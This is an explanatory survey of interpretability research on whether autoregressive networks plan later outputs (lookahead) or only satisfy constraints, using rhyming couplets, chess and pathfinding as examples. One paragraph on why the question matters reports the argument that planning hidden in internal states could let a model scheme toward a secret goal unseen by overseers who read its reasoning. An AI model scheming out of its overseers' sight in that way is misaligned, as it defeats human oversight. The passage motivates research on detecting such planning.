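# Telling lookahead apart from constraint satisfaction in autoregressive networks

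## What is the question, and what tools are used to answer it?

An autoregressive neural network produces a sequence one element at a time, choosing each element based on the ones before it. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text this way, and some game-playing networks produce moves this way. Yet distant parts of the output often fit together, as when an essay returns to its opening point or a poem rhymes. Researchers want to know whether the network computes something about the later parts before it reaches them.

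A two-line poem has become the usual small example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The network has to end the second line of a poem about a carrot with a word that rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense. One explanation is constraint satisfaction, in which the network writes "His hunger was like a starving" without any representation of how the line will end. At the final word, the sound of "grab it" (still present in the text) raises the probability of words that rhyme, the sense of the sentence raises the probability of hungry animals, and "rabbit" fits both. The other explanation is lookahead, in which the network computes a representation of "rabbit" before it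 starts the second line, and that representation helps cause it to write words that lead naturally to "rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account for general readers, reports that the research team expected to find constraint satisfaction but concluded in favour of lookahead.

The couplet fits either explanation, so evidence about the rhyme has to come from inside the network. Asking the model will not help, because its account of its own computation can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Inside the network, one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit.

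### How the network writes a line

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on such models. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

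Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule is:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

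In attention, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. The better a position's query matches another position's key, the more of that other position's value it receives. In a language model, a position can receive information only from itself and from earlier positions, so a hidden state at the end of the first line contains nothing copied from the second line. If it carries information about "rabbit", the network must have computed that information from the first line alone.

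After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In next-token prediction, training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the token that came next in the training text. To generate text, the software picks one token using the probabilities at the last position, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Earlier positions never receive anything from later ones, so their hidden states are the same on every run. Whatever the network computed at the line break therefore remains available to each position in the second line. When the network produces "rabbit", attention could retrieve the sound of "grab it", or it could retrieve something about the ending that the network had already computed at the line break. Most of the experiments on couplets try to distinguish these two routes.

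The software can choose each token greedily or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same first line may lead to "rabbit" on one occasion and "habit" on another. Lindsey and colleagues generated their couplet greedily, which gives the experimenter one definite future word to look for. Sampling is better for measuring how often an intervention changes the ending, and *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) samples 50 second lines for every first line it tests. Under sampling, though, the ending is not yet fixed when the line begins, so a hidden state could hold at most a set of candidate endings at that point, some more likely than others.

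Some of the best-known evidence comes from networks that are not autoregressive. The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a network that receives the whole board at once and returns a probability for each move in a single pass, with information free to flow between any two squares. Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, also receive the whole grid. In both games, the position contains nearly everything that a good move depends on, and the network does not have to keep its move consistent with a partly written text. Finding a later move represented inside such a network would show that training can produce lookahead, but would leave open whether training on text does. Some networks trained on the board game Othello, however, are fully autoregressive, because they receive a game as a list of moves and output the next one.

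### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) took 1,200 machine-written couplets, removed the second lines and had the models under study write new ones. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might end its line on "night". Ma and Rui saved the hidden states, trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the final word, and tested them on the other 200. The probes were linear, meaning that each multiplied the hidden state by a table of learned weights and turned the result into probabilities.

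If a probe at the line break correctly predicts "night" for couplets outside its training set, the hidden state there carries information about the ending, but the network may not use it. Ma and Rui point out that the line break may simply have picked up the sound of "fright" through attention, without any later computation reading it from there. A probe can also succeed because it is flexible, so a common check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

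Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in a hidden state. It replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding hidden state from another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a first run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the experimenter saves its hidden states. A second run on "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the answer changes to "Paris", that single hidden state was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. With a couplet, the experimenter can patch in the line-break hidden state from a poem whose first line ends on a different sound, then check whether the second line now ends on that sound.

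The choice of prompts determines what an activation patching experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with variations on a sentence about the Colosseum. Patching from an Italian translation locates where the network represents the language of the prompt, and patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates where it handles the landmark. Patching a hidden state from an intact run into an altered run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the original behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Either test can miss a component that matters. Restoring component A alone has no effect if the output also needs component B, and corrupting A alone has no effect if B is enough by itself. So a patch without effect is weak evidence that a component plays no part, and a patch with an effect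 supports conclusions only about the kind of prompt used.

Steering changes a hidden state by adding a vector to it. To push a poem from one rhyme to another, Maar and colleagues averaged the hidden states at a chosen position over 85 first lines with each sound, and used the difference:

new state = old state + 1.5 × (average for the target rhyme − average for the original rhyme)

They added the vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the model Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a vector pushing towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The change begins well before the last word, so steering can help study the middle of a line as well as its end. This result is evidence that the added direction influences the output, but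 the network may normally produce rhymes in a different way, since Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

All of these methods treat the hidden state, or a direction in it, as a whole. A transcoder breaks the computation into smaller parts. Individual neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output by way of a much longer intermediate vector:

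z = f(W₁h + b₁), MLP output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the MLP's input, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned. Training penalises errors in the prediction and activity in z, so most entries of z are zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature, which ideally responds to one concept. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probability it directly raises. Researchers can then trace which features activate which others on a given prompt and draw the result as a graph.

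Such a graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the network, which can be rough. In an 18-layer model that Barez and colleagues discuss, replacing every MLP with a transcoder's reconstruction left the most probable next token unchanged on only about half of the test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features across all layers to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, but still treat their graphs as hypotheses to test by intervening in the real model.

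Experimenters often intervene on features by ablation, which means removing a component, usually by setting its activity to zero, and measuring what gets worse. Hanna and Ameisen used the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The article has to agree with a noun that the model has not yet written. They found features for "accountant" active at the last word of the prompt, set them to zero and measured the probability of "an". If the probability falls, those features were contributing to the choice of article. If it doesn't change, another component may be compensating, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe with "backup" attention heads. Zero may also be an abnormal value for the component, so some experimenters substitute its average activity.

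A more recent method translates hidden states into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They tried the method on the carrot couplet with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions sometimes include false details, so the researchers used steering to check them.

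### Why researchers ask, and what they mean by planning

The question is partly of theoretical interest. The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and others have argued that a system which spends the same time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning. Maar and colleagues reply that such a system could still plan in simpler, heuristic ways, and that people plan ahead when they speak even though their general planning abilities are also limited. On this view, rhyming is a reasonable place to look for planning because it requires so little.

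The question also matters for safety, because people who oversee AI systems rely heavily on reading what the systems write, including their written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning confined to hidden states could let a model scheme, or pursue a secret goal, without alerting these overseers. Ma and Rui add that tests of behaviour alone may underestimate how much a model plans. However, planning a rhyme is very different from pursuing a secret goal, and Hanna and Ameisen observed little complex planning in the models they examined. The largest of these had 14 billion parameters (learned weights), which is small by current standards.

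Researchers use the word "planning" for different things. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when a model writes out a plan as text and then follows it, and implicit when the plan exists only in hidden states. Some earlier researchers used the term whenever they could extract future text from hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen object to this and require that a representation cause the later word and also shape the words leading up to it. Others use "planning" to mean search, the comparison of several possible continuations. "Lookahead" also has a second meaning. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) use it for a training method in which a network feeds its hidden states back into its own context for several steps before it commits to a token. This method adds forward-looking computation by design, whereas the couplet experiments look for it in models whose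 designers did not build it in.

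## What exactly would count as lookahead, and what as constraint satisfaction?

Lookahead and constraint satisfaction, the two explanations of the carrot couplet, are claims about what causes a network's present choice. A network is looking ahead if its representation of a later output or state affects that choice. Changing the representation while leaving the text alone would then tend to change the choice. A network that is only satisfying constraints, such as the grammar of the sentence, the topic or a rhyme sound, has no representation of a particular future for an experimenter to change.

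The definitions apply to single choices, because the same network may look ahead for one word and not for the next. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found that on programming problems Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, switched between planning and what they call improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next.

### Why the output alone cannot decide

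The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", from the experiments of Hanna and Ameisen, can lead to several professions. Suppose that only three endings are possible: "an accountant" with probability 0.6, "a bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "an auditor" with 0.1. The correct probability of "an" as the next token is then 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and that of "a" is 0.3. A network that predicts the article perfectly has to arrive at 0.7, a figure that depends on nouns it has not yet written. The same holds for every next-token probability:

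P(next token is x | text so far) = sum, over every continuation c, of P(x followed by c | text so far)

A system can predict well without looking ahead. A lookup table could store the entry "an 0.7, a 0.3" for this prompt and give the right answer without representing any profession. Another system could represent all three nouns and add up the probabilities of those that take "an". Both would output the same probabilities, so nobody could tell them apart from their output.

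The choice of "a" or "an" also doesn't show which noun is most likely. If the probabilities were instead 0.45 for "a bookkeeper", 0.35 for "an accountant" and 0.2 for "an auditor", greedy decoding would write "an", which has a total probability of 0.55, although the most probable complete ending is "a bookkeeper". *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) treats computing the next token's probability and finding the most probable complete sequence as separate problems, since the first can be quick even where the second is hard.

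A theory of lookahead by Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, builds on the same sum over futures. An energy-based model gives each complete sequence a single score, so it takes the ending into account by construction. Blondel and colleagues prove that an autoregressive model can reproduce its probabilities exactly if it scores each next token by this rule:

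score of next token = immediate reward + value of the text it leads to

The value is the logarithm of the total weight of all continuations from that point. In the first example, if the three endings have weights of 6, 3 and 1 and the articles have no reward of their own, the value after "an" is log(6 + 1) = log 7, and the value after "a" is log 3. Converting these scores into probabilities gives 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7 for "an", as before.

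Blondel and colleagues conclude that an autoregressive model "inherently has the ability to look ahead" if it learns the right scores. In this sense, the lookup table looks ahead too. Their proof treats the scores as entries in a table, with one entry for every pair of context and next token, so it establishes what the correct scores are but not how a network would compute them. They acknowledge that a real network has to estimate the value of all possible futures with an architecture that has access only to the past.

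Such a table would be too large for a real network. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) points out that a table can store the exact probabilities for any set of texts up to a given length, but that its size grows exponentially with the length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ different sequences of eight tokens. Exact summation is also infeasible, because finding the exact probability that a text of a given length ends in "love" means summing over all the texts that end that way, as *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates. A network therefore has to approximate. It might represent a few likely endings, which would be lookahead, or apply general rules about which words tend to follow others, which would not be lookahead.

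### What researchers can claim, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim is that a later output can be decoded from an earlier hidden state. This adds to behavioural evidence by showing that the model has information about the output before producing it. Hanna and Ameisen object that decoding is too easy. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe at "2" can probably predict the "6", even though the model only needs to add two at each step. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes a more general version of the problem, called breadcrumbs, in which a network can compute a feature because it helps to predict the next token, and the same feature happens to be useful several tokens later.

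With rhyme, a probe can also score well when the network hasn't yet chosen a word. Suppose that among second lines rhyming with "fright", 50% end on "night", 30% on "light" and 20% on "sight". A probe that detects only the rhyme sound does best by always predicting "night", which gives it 50% accuracy. If the network had already chosen the word and stored its choice, a probe could come close to 100%. Only accuracy above 50% is therefore evidence of a chosen word, and even that may be due to the subject of the first line. If first lines about sunrise usually lead to "light", a probe that detects the subject will score above 50% before the network has chosen a word.

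Looser scoring can hide whether a probe identifies the word or only its rhyme family. Ma and Rui report how often the correct word is among a probe's top five predictions, and how often its prediction has the right rhyme. In this three-word family, a probe that identified only the family could score 100% on both.

A stronger claim is that the decoded information causes the later output. Evidence for this comes from changing the hidden state and finding that the later word changes, which shows that later computation uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen give a hard case, the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation caused the later word without influencing the choice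 of "is".

Rhyme is another hard case. Suppose a network looks back at "grab it" only when it reaches the final word. Altering the hidden state at "grab it" will still change the ending, because it changes the constraint, even though the network never had a plan. An effect on the final word is more informative when the experimenter intervenes at a position other than the one that supplied the constraint.

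The next claim is that the representation also changes the steps in between. Evidence for this comes close to meeting the definition of lookahead, because the representation affects choices the network makes before it reaches the goal. But an intervention may change more than the goal. Suppose most of the first lines used to build a steering vector for "night" are about darkness. The vector will then carry the topic as well as the sound. Adding it may bring "moon" and "shadow" into the second line, and those words make "night" a more likely ending. The result looks like preparation for a rhyme even if the vector worked entirely through the topic.

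A network could pass this test with a fixed goal and some knowledge of which words usually lead there. It would do more if it represented what would follow from choosing a particular next step. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) shows a chess puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move wins only after the exchange on g6. If Leela, a non-autoregressive network, represents the rook move in advance, it may have represented the board after the exchange, or h4 might already stand out as a good square for the rook on the present board. To rule out the second explanation, an experimenter would have to show that the representation of the rook move depends on the knight move.

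The strongest claim is that the network searches, meaning that it compares several continuations. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves. Finding that a network represents several continuations at once does not show that it compares them. In the example of financial records, features for all three professions might be active, each raising the probability of its own article. The network would then be summing over continuations, as the formula above requires, without ranking them.

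Even a network that is given possible futures may not use the information in them. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a language model that examines sample continuations of the text before choosing its next token. The model outperformed ordinary models with more parameters on several tasks, but on some of them the benefit may have come from the additional computation rather than the content of the continuations. To demonstrate search, an experimenter has to change the content of one continuation and show that the network's preference among possible next tokens changes accordingly.

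### How the published definitions compare

Three groups have formally defined these ideas for language models. All three require causal evidence to establish planning, but their specific requirements differ.

| Definition | What the model represents | Effect on the later word | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A specific token or concept | Causes it, at least two tokens ahead | Causes a context that licenses it, meaning one that it fits |
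| Maar and colleagues | Properties of a goal, such as its rhyme family | Helps to cause it | Produces words that make the goal more likely |
| Nainani and colleagues | A later token that is absent from the prompt | Suppressing the feature removes it | Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one other before the goal |

Hanna and Ameisen call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning. Maar and colleagues use the same names more loosely. In their usage, a model plans forward when it creates a representation that encodes properties of the goal, and plans backward when it uses that representation to produce the words before the goal. The causal requirements in the table are part of what they call successful planning. Their definition also allows a broader range of goals, since a model that has selected a sound but not a word can satisfy it.

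To check whether a line leads up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues remove the first line and the last word of the second, then ask the model to complete what remains. For example, the model might still complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", even without a first line ending in "brick". Some completions will fall in the right rhyme family by chance, so they compare the rate of these completions with how often the model produces words from the other rhyme families. A rate above chance shows that the line favours the rhyme, but not why the model wrote it that way, because a topic carried over from the first line could have the same effect.

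Nainani and colleagues begin with individual features, each of which pushes the output in some direction. They rank the vocabulary by how strongly that direction favours each token, and if a later token appears near the top, they say the feature encodes it. They then steer against the feature by subtracting a multiple of its direction from the hidden state at some position, and have the model regenerate the continuation.

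Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning only if intervening on it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the goal, and removes the goal from the text. They label it improvisation if it affects the goal only at the position immediately before the goal, and "neither" if it encodes no later token. They reserve "can't say" for goals that already appear in the prompt and for interventions that produce nonsense.

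This procedure is more precise than the other two definitions, but it can be both too strict and too lenient. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the first three words are the same, "rabbit" does not count as a plan under the rule about the next token when the model is choosing "His", though it may count when the model is choosing "like". The rule can also be too lenient because any change to the words in between counts, even though the new line might suit the original goal just as well. Maar and colleagues instead ask whether the words make the goal more likely.

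Ranking tokens also brings back the problem of rhyme families. A feature for the sound of "night" may favour "night", "light" and "sight" together. It would then count as encoding whichever of these words the model eventually wrote, even if the model had not yet chosen among them. Nainani and colleagues do not present their definitions as complete, and they state their working assumptions, including that a feature which raises a token's probability is related to that token.

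### Cases on the border

Some plausible mechanisms fit neither explanation neatly, because the same stored information can serve as a constraint or a plan depending on when the network uses it. After processing the first line of a couplet, a network might store a summary of a later output, such as "the next line ends on the sound of 'night'". If the network uses the summary only when choosing the last word, the summary acts as a constraint, just as the rhyme word itself would, but in a more convenient place. If the summary also steers earlier words towards phrases that can end on that sound, it acts as a plan, although it specifies a family of words rather than a single word.

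Other stored information concerns the future even less directly. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on a stream of random numbers. At each step the correct answer was either the current number or a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten. Calculating the sine of each number as it arrives helps such a network at later steps, even when the current answer doesn't require it. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. The network prepares for later steps by storing a fact about an input it has already received, and that fact need not affect its current answer. Pre-caching alone is therefore not lookahead in the sense defined here.

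A network might also represent a goal without taking any steps towards it. In a story continuation that Hanna and Ameisen discuss, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. The model could have represented "fox" as a goal well before it wrote the phrase, but many animals are small and curious, so "small" and "curious" do little to prepare for "fox". Such a case would meet the condition for forward planning but not the one for backward planning. Some goals need no preparation, so failing the second condition does not always count against a model. A test of backward planning is informative only when different goals call for different steps.

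The hardest case to distinguish from lookahead is a learned rule of thumb. In chess, a knight "fork" attacks two pieces at once and often wins one of them. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network could learn to play forks purely from how they look on the board. Forks are good moves because of what happens afterwards, so the future helps explain why training produced the rule. But the network need not represent any later position when it applies the rule. To distinguish the two mechanisms, Jenner and colleagues look for small changes to the board that spoil the later moves but leave the familiar pattern intact. Such changes should have little effect on a shallow rule's output.

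A network can use lookahead and constraint satisfaction at the same time. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override lookahead in Leela. If so, the quality of a move is not enough to prove whether the network looked ahead.

### What "backward" can mean

A language model uses attention to retrieve information from earlier context, such as the sound of "grab it" for the second line. Constraint satisfaction depends on this retrieval.

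Backward planning means reasoning back from a goal. "Rabbit" comes after "starving" in the finished line, but a representation of "rabbit" helps cause "starving". Inside the network, the information still travels forward, from the line break to the positions that follow. The exact calculation that Blondel and colleagues describe similarly works backward from the values of complete sequences towards the first token, because the value of each step depends on the values of the steps after it.

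Jenner and colleagues use "backward in time" in a different sense. They found an attention head in Leela that often moves information from the square where a piece will land on the third move to the square where a piece will land on the first, counting each player's turn as one move. Both squares are in the input from the start, so the head moves information across the board, and "time" refers to the order of the moves in the game. An autoregressive language model cannot do the same, because its attention reaches only earlier positions in the text.

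Wu and colleagues explain that when there is an error in predicting a later token, training also adjusts the computations at earlier positions that contributed to it. Training on next-token prediction can therefore reward a network for preparing information in advance, even though each position's own task is only to predict the next token.

### Dead ends

Behaviour is more informative when a step that looks suitable now can make the goal unreachable. Suppose that a network has to write three digits, each either 0 or 1, under these conditions:

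- at least one of the first two digits is 1;
- if the first digit is 1, the third digit is 1;
- if the first digit is 1, the third digit is 0.

Starting with 1 satisfies the first condition and does not yet break either of the others. But the third digit would then have to be both 1 and 0, so no completion is possible. Starting with 0 leaves two solutions, 010 and 011. A network that only checks whether its next digit breaks a condition would not rule out the 1. If it reliably avoids dead ends like this one, its choices must depend on information about the completions, whether it computes that information during the puzzle or learned it in training.

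Ordinary text contains few true dead ends. After writing "a", a model can still get to "accountant" by writing "a qualified accountant". It can usually steer a half-written line of a couplet towards some rhyme in many ways, so a successful rhyme is weak evidence that the model prepared for it. Pathfinding puzzles are more demanding because several roads may leave the starting point while only one reaches the goal.

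Lin and colleagues use puzzles like the three-digit example to prove a limit on autoregressive models. Each sequence is a logical formula followed by digits that satisfy it. To decide whether the next digit can be 1, a model may have to determine whether any valid completion begins with 1, which is a famously hard problem for long formulas. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, an autoregressive model cannot always answer correctly if its size and computing time grow only moderately with the length of the puzzle. More training data does not remove this limit. A failure on a long puzzle may therefore mean that the network looked ahead but not far enough.

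Success on short puzzles is also ambiguous. For any fixed length, a large enough table can store which first digits lead to a solution, and a network may have memorised the answers to its training puzzles. Testing it on new puzzles from a set too large to store makes memorisation less likely, but the network could still be using a shortcut. In the three-digit example, it could learn to avoid a 1 whenever two conditions attached to that digit contradict each other, without representing any of the sequences that might follow.

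## If later words can be read from hidden states, is the network planning them?

Researchers can often decode later words from an earlier hidden state, and some call this planning. It is planning only if the network uses the information about those words before it reaches them. The state may instead hold a fact copied from the prompt that makes the continuation predictable, or something computed for the next token that happens to be useful for later ones.

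### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one in GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers. For example, the model completes "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The model predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", and they wanted to know whether that state also contains information about "York".

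"Future Lens" compares two ways of reading later tokens from a hidden state. One uses a linear probe to predict the later token. The other transplants the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt and lets the model continue from there. Transplants worked best when the unrelated prompt consisted of ten artificial vectors trained to draw out later tokens. This version matched the model's own choice of the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for a linear probe at a middle layer and 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which uses only counts of which token tends to follow which.

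Some of the difference may come from the decoder. When the target is "York", the procedure supplies "New" along with the transplanted state, and the state then passes through the remaining layers of a six-billion-parameter model. If the state encoded only "Madison Square Garden", those layers might still produce "York". Pal and colleagues similarly suggest that a linear decoder may be unable to recover the endings of long words, but that they may be accessible with the help of the model's own weights. They do not call their result planning, and they tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

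### Whole responses and paragraphs

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead. They trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden state at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the full response:

- its length;
- the number of steps in a maths solution;
- the animal that would appear in a story;
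- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning;
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

The probes beat chance on all six in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, even when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have processed the prompt.

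However, the prompt alone largely determines most of these properties. Some questions call for long answers, and difficult ones tend to get wrong answers. A probe that detects difficulty will therefore predict errors, but this is hardly evidence that the network planned them. The objection that Hanna and Ameisen illustrate with the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 applies here too, since predictable output is easy to decode without any plan.

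The training data raise another doubt because Dong and colleagues included hidden states from partway through responses, a few tokens before the animal or the chosen option appeared. They kept each original example and its shortened copies in the same split, which suggests that the test sets also contained such states. One of their sample stories introduces "a chatty parrot", and a state taken after "chatty" makes the parrot much easier to guess.

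They also probed for two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, throughout the response. Probe accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, a stretch of local writing and then a clearer plan. But the late rise would also occur without a plan, because the accumulating text narrows down what can follow. The dip is also hard to interpret, because a plan stored at the end of the prompt would remain available through attention even if later positions held no copy of it.

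*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) defines planning by decodability alone, so a model plans a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded before the model generates it. The researchers applied two decoders to the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, at the break between two paragraphs. The first inserted these states into a blank context and let the model write. The second used a linear map to convert them into a vector that a separate network could turn into text. The researchers then scored how close each result was in meaning to the paragraph the model had written, with 1 as the maximum.

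| What was available for producing the paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A blank context | 0.20 |
| The states at the break, transplanted | 0.43 |
| The paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| The states at the break, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| All of the preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the paragraph break contain about as much information about the next paragraph as five of its tokens do, and most of that information is about the topic. With the linear map, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details with supporting facts.

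The topic could have come from the prompts, which asked for a document with a given title and listed the subjects to cover. A network that carries those instructions forward is satisfying a constraint in its context. None of the baselines supplied the document's subject without the rest of the text, so the scores cannot distinguish constraint satisfaction from planning.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested the larger Gemma 2 9B on 20 pairs of paragraphs about unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. The decoded text's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The states at the break therefore contain more than the document's general subject. But the decoded text barely reflects the new topic until the model has to start writing about it, and the researchers describe the model as relatively myopic. They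 leave open how much the decoded information affects what the model writes.

### Replacing the decoded state

Hanna and Ameisen tested for such an effect in the animal task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. They kept the stories that led to the four most common animals and trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores are similar to the original result and did not depend on states from partway through the response.

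They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and patched the last token's hidden states from the second prompt into the first at every layer. If those states had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change.

The information the probes decoded mostly did not determine the outcome. For instance, a story set by a pond might make a frog likely. A probe could detect information about the pond at the end of the prompt, while the model used the earlier story sentence to generate the animal. The patch left that sentence intact, so it cannot rule out a choice stored across several earlier positions. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that other features may also need changing, and that the patch worked better in Llama-3-8B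 than in the other models.

### How far ahead the information reaches

A probe's score depends partly on how much the probe itself can learn. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, therefore used mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They trained an auxiliary network to compress all the hidden states over a prompt, apart from those in the last layer, into one of a fixed number of codes. Another auxiliary network did the same for the last-layer state behind each later token. They counted how often each prompt code *a* occurred with each later code *b* and computed

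I(A; B) = sum over all pairs of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If each side has two equally common codes, the result is one bit when the prompt code always determines the later one and zero when the two are independent. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each value by the largest in its comparison, so the scaled values show where the shared information is concentrated but not how much there is in total.

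Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on different tasks. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. It lasted much longer on pathfinding puzzles, where the prompt lists a graph's connections in random order and the model has to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prompt states carried more information about the second than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work back from the goal, but they point out that the second node may simply be less uncertain.

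They caution that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole path, so the full hidden states would contain enough to predict every later state. The measured decline in mutual information depends on what the compression keeps. A slow decline is consistent with either a stored path or a stored map of the graph that the model uses at each step.

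The same study examined whether the hidden states contain information about routes the model does not take. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy, with no nodes in common. For the puzzles the model solved, its prompt states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. Retaining information about a second correct path does not amount to search, because the model may never have compared the two. It could also have identified nodes connected to both the start and the goal, and both correct paths would contain such nodes.

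### Training a network without credit for preparation

Wu and colleagues asked whether later tokens can be decoded from hidden states because the network prepares for them (pre-caching) or as a by-product of predicting the next token (breadcrumbs). To find out, they trained networks that could not learn to pre-cache.

During training, each prediction receives a loss, a number that measures how wrong it was. The gradient is the rate at which the total loss changes as each weight changes, and training uses it to adjust the weights. The network applies the same weights at every position, but the gradient can be split according to where it applied them. Let ℓ₃ be the loss at position 3 and θ₁ the weights as used at position 1. For a text with three predictions,

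ordinary gradient = ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃ + ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂

The last three terms give the computation at an earlier position credit for improving a later prediction. Myopic training removes them:

myopic gradient = ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃

The network still runs as usual, so position 3 can attend to positions 1 and 2. But the weight updates treat the earlier hidden states as fixed numbers. The network can therefore learn to make better use of what earlier positions contain, but training does not reward it for making those positions more useful to later ones. The myopia gap is how much higher this network's loss is than an ordinary network's, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

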